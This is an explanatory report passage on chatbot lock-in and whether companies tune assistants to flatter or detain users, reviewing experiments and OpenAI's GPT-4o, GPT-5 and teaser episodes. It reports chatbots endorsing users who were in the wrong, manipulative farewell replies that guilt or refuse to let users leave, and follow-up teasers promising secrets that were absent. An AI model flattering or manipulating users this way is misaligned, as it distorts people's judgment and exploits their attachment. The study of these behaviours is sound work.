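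The two estimates of how long ChatGPT subscribers stay differ mainly because they cover different groups. YipitData finds that 80% of subscribers who weren't also paying for Claude were still subscribed six months later, while in the card data only 55% of new customers lasted that long. But YipitData started with everyone subscribed on 31 December, many of whom had already got past the first weeks, when the risk of cancelling is high. Among OpenAI customers in the card data who had lasted six months, 82% lasted another six, which is close to YipitData's figure. YipitData's email panel misses some cancellations, so its 80% may be slightly too high.

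Market shares also depend on what is counted. The analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% in May 2026, against 58% in Zou's survey a month later. Counting each person once for every assistant they use gives a leader whose users also try its rivals a smaller share than counting only each person's main assistant. In Zou's data, ChatGPT is the main assistant of 58% of people but makes up only 29% of all the assistants people used that month, and this share of use could fall for a year even if nobody changed their main assistant.

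Researchers also disagree about what happens when a company launches a new model. A study of app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, summarised by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, found that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that one assistant was taking users from another. The card data show more switching around those launches. Both findings can be right, because people may add free chatbots but replace paid ones. They can download a free app without deleting the old one, while a second subscription costs another $20 a month.

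### Where the stickiness comes from

Brand mainly affects what people try first. ChatGPT comes to mind most readily, and most consumers still pick it when offered a choice, according to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026*. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 72% of ChatGPT's users said it was their first AI chatbot, compared with 20% of Gemini's. Many people also trust chatbots they know by name but don't use. When Zou asked people to rank the providers they trusted, 54% of those who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it put it in their top three. The figure was 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude.

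Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three for trust, about the same as for ChatGPT among its users. Among people who ranked both, 59% put Claude higher. This may be because using Claude builds trust or because people who already trust it choose to use it. Either way, ChatGPT's lead doesn't seem to depend on its users trusting it more than Claude.

A strong brand can also reduce the pressure to appeal to new users. If ChatGPT's fame raises the probability S that a new user chooses it over a rival from 50% to 80%, S(1 − S) falls from 0.25 to 0.16 for both OpenAI and the rival.

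Habit is harder to measure. According to *Dream machine*, 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users use it on an average day, compared with 21% for Gemini. ChatGPT's users may return more often out of habit, or because it helps them more. Zou asked people directly how much habit explained their choice of assistant. Claude's users gave habit the least weight of any group Zou reports, but still rated it 3.3 out of 5.

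Awan and colleagues found that ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had come to it after another chatbot rated it 2.82. They attribute the gap to people judging later assistants by the one they learned on. That may be part of the explanation, but the second group had only 39 people, many of whom presumably still preferred the chatbot they had used first. Also, people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had often stopped using it before anyone asked them.

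Habits learned at work could carry over to personal use. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* argues that a worker who has learned one company's assistant has already overcome the biggest obstacle to using it at home. Copilot's usage is some evidence against this. A fifth of its users have it through an employer or a school, the highest figure for any assistant in Zou's survey, but its share of work tasks is about twice its share of personal ones. People seem able to use one assistant at work and a different one at home.

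A default can evidently get people to try an assistant that they then don't choose for anything important. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority has opened proceedings over it, according to ICLE, a law and economics think tank. Being in WhatsApp has made Meta AI about as well known as Claude and brought it a fifth of AI users each month, but almost none of them rely on it.

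Gemini, which comes with many Android phones, has done far better. Its main users are the least likely to give some tasks to another assistant (38%, against 51% of Claude's), yet they also report the lowest switching costs, at 2.9 out of 5. They are only weakly locked in, but they apparently haven't felt like looking at alternatives. A rival's slightly better answers won't win over users who never see them.

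Stored memory is the source of lock-in that people worry about most and the one with the least evidence. The rising chance of staying in the card data could mean that every month of conversations makes leaving harder, but it could also come from sorting, with the least attached users leaving first. In late 2025, when Awan and colleagues asked what people most wanted from their favourite chatbot, memory that lasted across conversations came second, after making images and videos. Losing track of context was the third most common complaint. Stored memory can't yet have done much to keep the users who complained of this.

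Chatbots have since become better at remembering users, but this probably still discourages switching only for subjects where a long history matters. A user could tell a new chatbot about her job and allergies in five minutes, or transfer that information with an import tool.

Connected accounts work differently because the valuable data are stored outside the chatbot. At the start of 2026, Google began letting Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Google still had the lowest subscriber retention of the four providers. This is weak evidence about whether the feature keeps subscribers, since the card data end in April 2026 and the people in the one-year figures signed up long before the feature existed.

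A user who switches from Gemini to ChatGPT can reconnect her email in a minute if ChatGPT can also read it. The connection locks her in if the company that holds her data blocks rival chatbots. ICLE reports an early dispute over such access, in which Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent, a program that acts for users online, went into customers' accounts and disguised itself as a person browsing. If companies like Amazon and Google can decide which assistants get access, they will largely determine how hard it is to switch.

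A personal agent that shops, books and pays bills would hold payment details and standing instructions as well as a memory of the user, who would also have come to trust it not to buy the wrong flight. Anyone switching to a rival would have to rebuild all of this, and mistakes in the first weeks could cost them money. PYMNTS reports in *For Consumer AI, Distribution Is Becoming the Deciding Factor* that about 10% of consumers already bring 25 or more tasks to AI, including budgeting and travel planning. For them, agents could plausibly make switching harder than anything chatbots have done so far. Nobody has yet measured whether people with agents stay longer than similar people without them.

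### Casual users, subscribers and attached users

Casual users have little to lose by switching. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults how much money they would accept to give up all chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40, up from $3.40 the previous July. Most people should lose less by switching from one chatbot to another, since they would still have a chatbot.

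Yet casual users don't seem to look for alternatives. In Zou's survey, people valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month. But when ChatGPT began to show adverts, it kept growing, even though Claude and Gemini were offering free chats without them. People may exaggerate in surveys, and a labelled advert below an answer is less annoying than a sponsored answer. Still, some users probably disliked the adverts and stayed anyway, out of habit or because they didn't know that the alternatives had none. This lock-in is fragile, because a friend's recommendation could quickly end it. While it lasts, though, the company faces little danger from a small change in how its chatbot talks.

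The incentive to tune a chatbot for retention depends on how long subscribers have been paying. In the model of a company's gain, with profits discounted by 5% a month, the incentive to make someone slightly keener to stay is about 1.7 times as strong at a 77% chance of staying, the figure for OpenAI's customers in their first month, as at 97%, the figure after half a year. A company would therefore gain most from tuning its chatbot to keep new subscribers, who also know least about what it is normally like. Long-standing subscribers are fairly secure from month to month, but they will leave when they have another chatbot that they prefer. A quarter of the people who had both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025 were paying only for Claude by the summer.

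Emotionally attached users are almost impossible to identify in these data. A card statement doesn't show whether someone uses Claude to write software or to talk about her divorce. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the mean payment needed was $124.50, eleven times the median, so a minority must have asked for very large sums. Some will be lonely people who dread losing a confidant, and others will be freelancers who would miss their deadlines. Zou finds that about a third of AI users have used an assistant for companionship, with no clear trend by age, though surely far fewer have become attached to one.

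The low switching costs that economists find for other users are probably a poor guide to people who have grown fond of a chatbot's personality. A rival could match the chatbot's answers and copy its memories without replacing that personality.

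## Whether users stay with chatbots that flatter or detain them

Much of lock-in's effect on a company depends on whether flattery makes people want to stay. In the model of a company's gain, this is the quantity a, which is positive if tuning attracts users and negative if it repels them. Researchers can measure it by how people rate a chat as soon as it ends, whether they come back the next day, or whether they still use the chatbot months later. These measures can give different results. A man who has quarrelled with his wife might rate a soothing answer highly, return the next evening for another, and give up on the chatbot months later because it never disagrees with him. Most experiments measure only immediate ratings or people's own predictions of whether they will come back.

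### Agreement compared with condemnation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provide the best-known evidence that flattery attracts people. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what users have done. The models did so 49% more often than people, or 50% more often according to the 2025 preprint of the same title. The gap appears to be in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models' rate, 48 points higher, would be about 87%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

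The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it 8 to 9% more. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

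When a chatbot agreed with people about a conflict, they became surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Half of those who received a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who received a critical one.

All of this happened in one sitting, so nobody had a chance to return. A bigger limitation is that the comparison chatbot told every user they had behaved badly, and no company sells a chatbot like that. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Their agreeable version endorsed people about as often as commercial chatbots do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company would lose users by making its chatbot much harsher, but it can't show that a company would gain users by flattering them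 more than it already does.

### More flattery than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested that second change. About 1,500 Americans each faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. They said which way they were leaning and then, in about two-thirds of cases, chatted with an AI for up to four minutes before deciding. One version of the AI imitated ChatGPT's usual manner, and the other was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. In the ordinary version, 62% of the AI's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in the more flattering one.

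After each chat, people rated it out of 5 and chose whether a later chat should use the same chatbot or a different one, knowing that the choice might count. The more flattering version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of 65%, though the evidence for this last effect is weak. On the model's logistic curve, that is a change of about −0.07 in the wish to stay, whereas most of the model's examples assumed +0.1. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made people 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again, so the upgrade had nearly four times as large an effect as the extra flattery.

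Choosing which chatbot to use later in the same hour is closer to real behaviour than stating an intention, but it doesn't show whether people would return the next day. The researchers also picked the topics, and people are more likely to want comfort when asking whether they were right to leave a husband than when asking about a stranger's tax bill.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but nearly three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Since 2024, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by 0.24 points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. Chatbots have gained many more close rivals in that time, so this is some evidence against the idea that competition steadily increases flattery.

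It is not conclusive, though, because the researchers gave every model the same system prompt and rated only its first reply. The main comparison would therefore miss any flattery that a company adds through its own prompt or that builds up over a long conversation, although the researchers also checked some replies from ChatGPT itself.

### Why people may like some flattery but not more

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and a challenging one. GPT-4o affirms people even without instructions to do so, so the researchers made the neutral version by passing its replies through the model a second time to remove the affirming language. In one experiment, 500 people had a short chat with each version and picked the one they would most like to continue talking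 to. About 55% picked the flattering version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

| Experiment | Flattering version compared with | Version people preferred | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
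| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that condemned the user's behaviour | Flattering | Ratings and stated intention to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | Flattering | Choice after three short chats |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | Ordinary, by a little | Ratings and choice for a later chat in the same session |

The three results are compatible if people like a chatbot more as it becomes more agreeable, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann call this the users' "bliss point" and suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to it. People preferred a chatbot at 62% to one at 77%, so if liking falls off equally fast on either side of the bliss point, that point must be below about 70%, halfway between the two. If a neutral chatbot would be at 50% and people want more support than that, the bliss point must be above 50%.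 These bounds are very rough because the experiments covered different topics, and people probably want more support after a broken engagement than when estimating someone's tax.

A company with no other reason to flatter would stop at the bliss point. But if flattery also keeps people chatting, and the extra time earns money from adverts, the company gains by flattering slightly more, because a small increase past the bliss point drives away almost no users. It stops when a further increase would lose as much revenue from departing users as it would gain from extra chatting.

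Lock-in affects where the company stops. In the model, with profits discounted by 5% a month, annoying a user with a 98% chance of staying costs the company less than half as much as annoying one with an 80% chance. If liking falls with the square of the distance from the bliss point, the company would go about 2.3 times as far past that point with the more locked-in user. Under a flat subscription, where users' extra time only costs the company money, it would stop slightly short of the bliss point, and lock-in would make it stop further short. The model leaves out the value of any lasting attachment that flattery creates, which would push the company towards more flattery in both cases.

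The bliss point reflects only what users like, and the amount of flattery that benefits them may be lower. The evidence on this is mixed. In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect decisions, 82% had expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Extra flattery removed most of the chatbot's effect in bringing people together. So for decisions like these, the usual amount of flattery didn't stop the chatbot from helping, but more would have made it less useful. Personal conflicts are less reassuring, because people in them often strongly want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

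### What happens over several weeks

It takes more than one chat to show whether people tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to the flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

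People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster, even though the flattering chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. Other ratings, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed flat or declined slightly. There was little sign in three weeks that people come to dislike flattery they enjoyed in small doses, as Steven Adler worries they do, though he may still be right over a year.

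The trial can't show whether people would have come back by choice. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three versions. But the researchers paid people for their time and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing, incentives that most chatbots don't offer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also followed people for three weeks and reports that 85% completed the study, but that doesn't measure voluntary use either.

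By the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others. If people started taking such problems to a flattering chatbot instead of to friends and family, total chatbot use would rise. A company could then gain from flattery even without a rival to take users from, unlike the lone platform in Ichihashi and Kim's model when attention is scarce.

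Companies' own tests are the best evidence on whether people return. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on daily return rates, and on Chai, choosing replies by their past engagement raised retention by more than 30%. These results suggest that tuning attracted users over days or weeks. They may still be compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings, because people bring ChatGPT their own problems, and before the change GPT-4o may have flattered users less than they liked. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version too soon to show whether users would have tired of it by the summer.

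*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of social chatbot users, with a follow-up to check whether they were still using them. Each step up the study's scale of how intensively people interacted with a chatbot at the start was associated with nearly double the odds of continuing (odds ratio 1.95). Using the chatbot for companionship made no significant difference, and neither did confiding in it. The result for confiding is weak evidence against the idea that people stay because they have told a chatbot their secrets. However, intensive users may have liked chatbots more to begin with, and the study didn't vary how much the chatbots flattered users.

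### Chatbots that make it hard to say goodbye

Flattery makes a conversation more pleasant, while other kinds of tuning lengthen it without improving it. De Freitas and colleagues found that keeping people chatting can also make them want to quit the app. This trade-off depends heavily on how the chatbot replies when they say goodbye.

In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both.

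| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| A refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A claim that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

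Needy and controlling replies made people angry, and many wrote back mainly to object. Guilt had no measurable effect on how long they stayed, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a chatbot after 15 minutes. About three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. A company that used these replies would gain a minute of use but risk losing the user, a trade that lock-in can make profitable.

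The chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say is more troubling, because it kept people chatting longest and left them no more inclined to quit than an ordinary farewell did. As far as these experiments can show, a is about zero, so a company has little to lose by using the hint, whether or not its users are locked in. Whether it does so depends mostly on whether the extra time earns money. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so a company could use it on newcomers who have formed no attachment.

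Still, people who don't mind a hint when they read one such exchange about an invented app may come to resent getting one every night for a month. The teasers that ChatGPT added to its answers early in 2026 relied on the same curiosity, and users complained about them publicly until OpenAI cut them back.

Companies also differ in how much they use such tactics. One version of the paper reports them in an average of 37% of goodbyes across five apps, ranging from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, never used them. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five, sold no premium extras at the time. With only one such app, we can't separate the effect of its mission from that of its revenue model, but it shows that a companion app can let people leave. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have very long sessions and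 still lose many of their users over time, so the long sessions don't seem to have made users loyal.

### How people notice flattery

A company that overdoes flattery risks losing users who notice and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people had become suspicious because ChatGPT praised every question they asked. Others tested it by giving it bad business ideas to see whether it would object, pretending to be someone else, or asking the same thing in different ways and watching the answer change. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise.

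Many users found the praise irritating, and some lost trust in the answers. But they usually tried to fix the problem, for example by telling ChatGPT to play a harsh critic. Others wanted the affirmation, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. So some of the users whom flattery could harm most easily may also be among those who would suffer most from losing a flattering chatbot.

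These posts can't show how common such awareness is, because the researchers searched for words related to flattery on a forum for people interested enough in ChatGPT to discuss it. Cheng and colleagues found much less awareness in their experiments. Participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but flattery influenced their judgment just as much.

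Experience with AI may help somewhat. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together among those who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. One explanation is that regular users expect a chatbot to take their side, so they give its agreement less weight. But they may also differ in other ways, such as being better at getting information out of it.

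One of the easiest ways to notice flattery is to compare different chatbots' answers. But more than half the people in Zou's survey relied on one main assistant for everything, and someone who asks only ChatGPT about her marriage has nothing to compare its answer with. Lock-in can therefore make users less aware of flattery as well as less able to act on it, which complicates the view that awareness matters but lock-in doesn't.

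### Tone compared with capability

People choose a chatbot for more than its manner. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LMMs*, used about 242,000 comparisons from 2024 and 2025 on LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Because the models are unnamed, brand and habit can't affect the vote.

On average, people preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked a negative tone. They also disliked tentative replies, so a company that wants its chatbot to admit what it doesn't know may please users less. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 12% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, although Anthropic's models changed little. This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophancy has shown no upward trend, because a chatbot can become more cheerful without agreeing more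 often.

Capability still mattered more overall. Caoui estimates that the value people got from chatbots grew by 38 to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and that more intelligent models accounted for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain for coding. For practical guidance, which includes much of the advice people ask for, 44 to 47% of the gain came from tone, readability and formatting. A company can therefore attract programmers mainly by building a more intelligent model, but people who want advice value a more appealing style almost as much as intelligence.

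These votes are immediate ratings, and an average conversation on the site lasts only 1.3 rounds. Visitors are also more technical than most chatbot users. LMArena voters have no history with the model they are judging and lose nothing by voting against it, so the votes can't measure how attached people become to a chatbot's manner. Many ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a more capable model, which suggests that some of them preferred a familiar personality to better answers.

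## What companies did when their lead was secure and when it was threatened

OpenAI's conduct as its lead shrank doesn't neatly fit either of two predictions about how a secure lead affects a company. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. If a secure lead makes a company less inclined to flatter its users, OpenAI should have flattered them least in early 2025 and more as its rivals caught up. If a secure company exploits its users instead, OpenAI should have behaved worst in early 2025.

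A company's lead can also shrink without its lock-in weakening. ChatGPT's memory improved while OpenAI's lead was shrinking, so switching may have become harder for its regular users. The episodes below are therefore better evidence about rivalry than about switching costs.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began training ChatGPT on users' preferences while its lead was still large. Researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. People involved in the training said the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version that users tended to prefer in experiments, but said in its *Model Release Notes* that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the answers differed. Training on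 users' choices in this way can make a chatbot more flattering even if nobody at the company intends it.

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, chose the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested them on some of ChatGPT's users. The winner was a version known internally as HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. The company's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022.

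HH's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users were soon mocking the new version, which told one of them that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, GG. This was only a partial correction, because GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

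Public ridicule is the best-documented reason for the withdrawal, and it can hurt a company even if no users leave. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to block launches over personality problems even when A/B tests looked good.

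This episode is evidence that a large lead isn't enough to produce restraint, and weaker evidence that the lead caused the flattery. The market was growing fast, so OpenAI still had many new users to win, and it may not have felt secure. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had roughly 600 million monthly users, Gemini had about 400 million, and Meta's assistant had over a billion, according to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. However, few people rely on Meta's assistant.

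### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI said that it cared more about whether people finished what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, though it also tracked return visits. ChatGPT would now suggest breaks during long sessions, and it would soon help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend instead of giving them an answer. OpenAI argued that this was good business because people whom ChatGPT helped would subscribe for the long term.

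Within weeks, OpenAI had reason to doubt this argument from long-term trust. In the same month, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to contradict delusions. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford later found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, and by 15 August it was also making GPT-5 warmer, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*.

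So OpenAI made its default model less flattering while Gemini was gaining on it, then partly backed down, more because of users attached to the old model, GPT-4o, than because of users tempted by a rival. Their attachment hindered an improvement. It could also bring in revenue, since anyone who wanted GPT-4o now had to pay at least $20 a month. But restricting GPT-4o to paying users also kept the much larger group of free users on the safer model, which makes it hard to call this simple exploitation.

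The attached users had influence well out of proportion to their number. OpenAI found that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users. Yet when Altman held a livestream Q&A in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others.

### Code orange and code red

In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Gemini had grown from 450 million users in July to 650 million in October, according to The Daily Upside.

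The most direct evidence that competition adds to the pressure is that the head of ChatGPT linked a threat from rivals, a less validating chatbot personality and a target for daily use. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier or quirkier personality. Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

But OpenAI could also meet a target for daily users by giving better answers, and some of its changes that month reduced the risk of dependence. It trained GPT-5 to recognise distress more reliably. It also added a section to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

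Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red" on 1 December, after Google's new Gemini model beat OpenAI's on important benchmarks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including adverts and agents. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to answer more kinds of question, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

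The memo also told employees to make "better use of user signals", as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. These signals include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Relying on them had also increased daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst side effects and could now enjoy the benefits.

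In terms of the model of a company's gain, OpenAI responded to the threat by giving more weight to attracting and keeping users and, for the time being, less to what it could earn from their extra time. This fits the view that lock-in weakens the pressure to please users, since the fear of losing them led OpenAI to turn to their ratings again.

It is much less clear whether ChatGPT then became more flattering. OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational in January 2026 but "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. At a Fortune (2025) conference, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described the code red as mostly a way to speed up model improvements. By February Altman was telling employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. Better models,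 user signals and Google's publicity for AI in general could each have contributed to that growth.

On 13 February OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Its lead was under threat and the model kept some users attached, but OpenAI had little revenue to lose by retiring it. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, about 0.1% of its revenue at the time. By the Wall Street Journal's account there could be hundreds of thousands of them, but the loss would still be small.

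However, OpenAI also faced 13 lawsuits over deaths and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers say their cases forced the decision. People briefed on it told the Journal that the company had struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. Both explanations could be true, and neither has much to do with Gemini.

### Teasing follow-up offers

ChatGPT was already enticing users with offers of more help before either alarm. In September 2025, the journalist Lila Shroff described how it kept proposing headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last, according to Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025). So neither the code red nor ChatGPT's adverts, which began in February 2026, can have been the original cause of these offers.

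Complaints became much more common in March 2026. On 3 March, OpenAI announced an update in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), saying it improved "conversational flow", reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and directly reflected user feedback. Four days later, Reddit users were sharing the teasers they had received. Some said ChatGPT never revealed the promised secret, or that there wasn't one. Within two days, others had posted instructions for stopping the teasers, according to MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*.

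MediaCat UK suggests two possible explanations for the teasers. OpenAI may have wanted people to use ChatGPT more so that it could sell more adverts, since 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Or the teasers may have spread because people in tests replied to them. OpenAI didn't respond to MediaCat UK's questions. An attempt to remove dead ends could also plausibly produce teasers by accident, because a chatbot trained to avoid awkward endings may learn to keep every conversation going.

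OpenAI cut the teasers nine days after the Reddit discussion, while its advertising business was expanding. That makes it somewhat less likely that the teasers were a deliberate plan to raise revenue, though the company might have had such a plan and dropped it once people noticed. A later complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Serious Report*, describes GPT-5.6 adding suggestions for next steps after the user had told it not to. One complaint can't show how common this is, and a suggested next step is often useful.

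In October 2026, people on TikTok told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its farewells. The chatbot recalled dates, events and small habits from their past conversations, according to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026). These posts are poor evidence of deliberate tuning, since the users were joking and people share the most striking replies. They do illustrate how stored memory can strengthen attachment, because a chatbot new to the user couldn't write such a farewell.

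### How far competition explains OpenAI's changes

The table lists OpenAI's main changes alongside ChatGPT's position at the time. The last column is a judgement about whether each change probably increased or reduced engagement tuning.

| Period | ChatGPT's position | What OpenAI did | Engagement tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to April 2025 | Far ahead in app share | Trained GPT-4o on users' preferences and released HH | More |
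| Late April 2025 | Far ahead in app share | Withdrew HH and restored GG | Less |
| August 2025 | Ahead, with Gemini growing | Replaced GPT-4o, then restored it for subscribers and made GPT-5 warmer | Less, then more |
| October 2025 | Under strong pressure | Set a daily-user goal, offered more personalities and discouraged emotional reliance | Mixed |
| December 2025 | Under strong pressure | Called for better use of user signals and delayed adverts | Probably more |
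| February 2026 | Growing again, with a smaller share | Retired GPT-4o | Less |
| March 2026 | Growing, with rivals still gaining | Cut the teasers after complaints | Less |

Managers pushed harder for engagement when the lead was threatened. Both alarms came while Gemini was gaining. Chatbots did not clearly become more flattering at those times. The worst known case of flattery came when the lead was largest, and most reductions in flattery followed public complaints or evidence of harm. The most likely explanation is that competition affects how hard managers push for more use, while scandals and better tests affect which methods they still consider acceptable.

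A handful of episodes at one company cannot prove this. Some other changes over the same months could explain the pattern without competition. OpenAI started testing new models for sycophancy only after April 2025, which would have made later versions less flattering regardless of what Google did. It had also learned from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

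When Turley became head of ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI had been hiring many people from technology companies whose business was keeping users on a screen, and these hires may have brought those companies' habits with them. But in early 2023, when ChatGPT had far fewer rivals, Turley's team had already started to track how often people used it. Some colleagues found this controversial and asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

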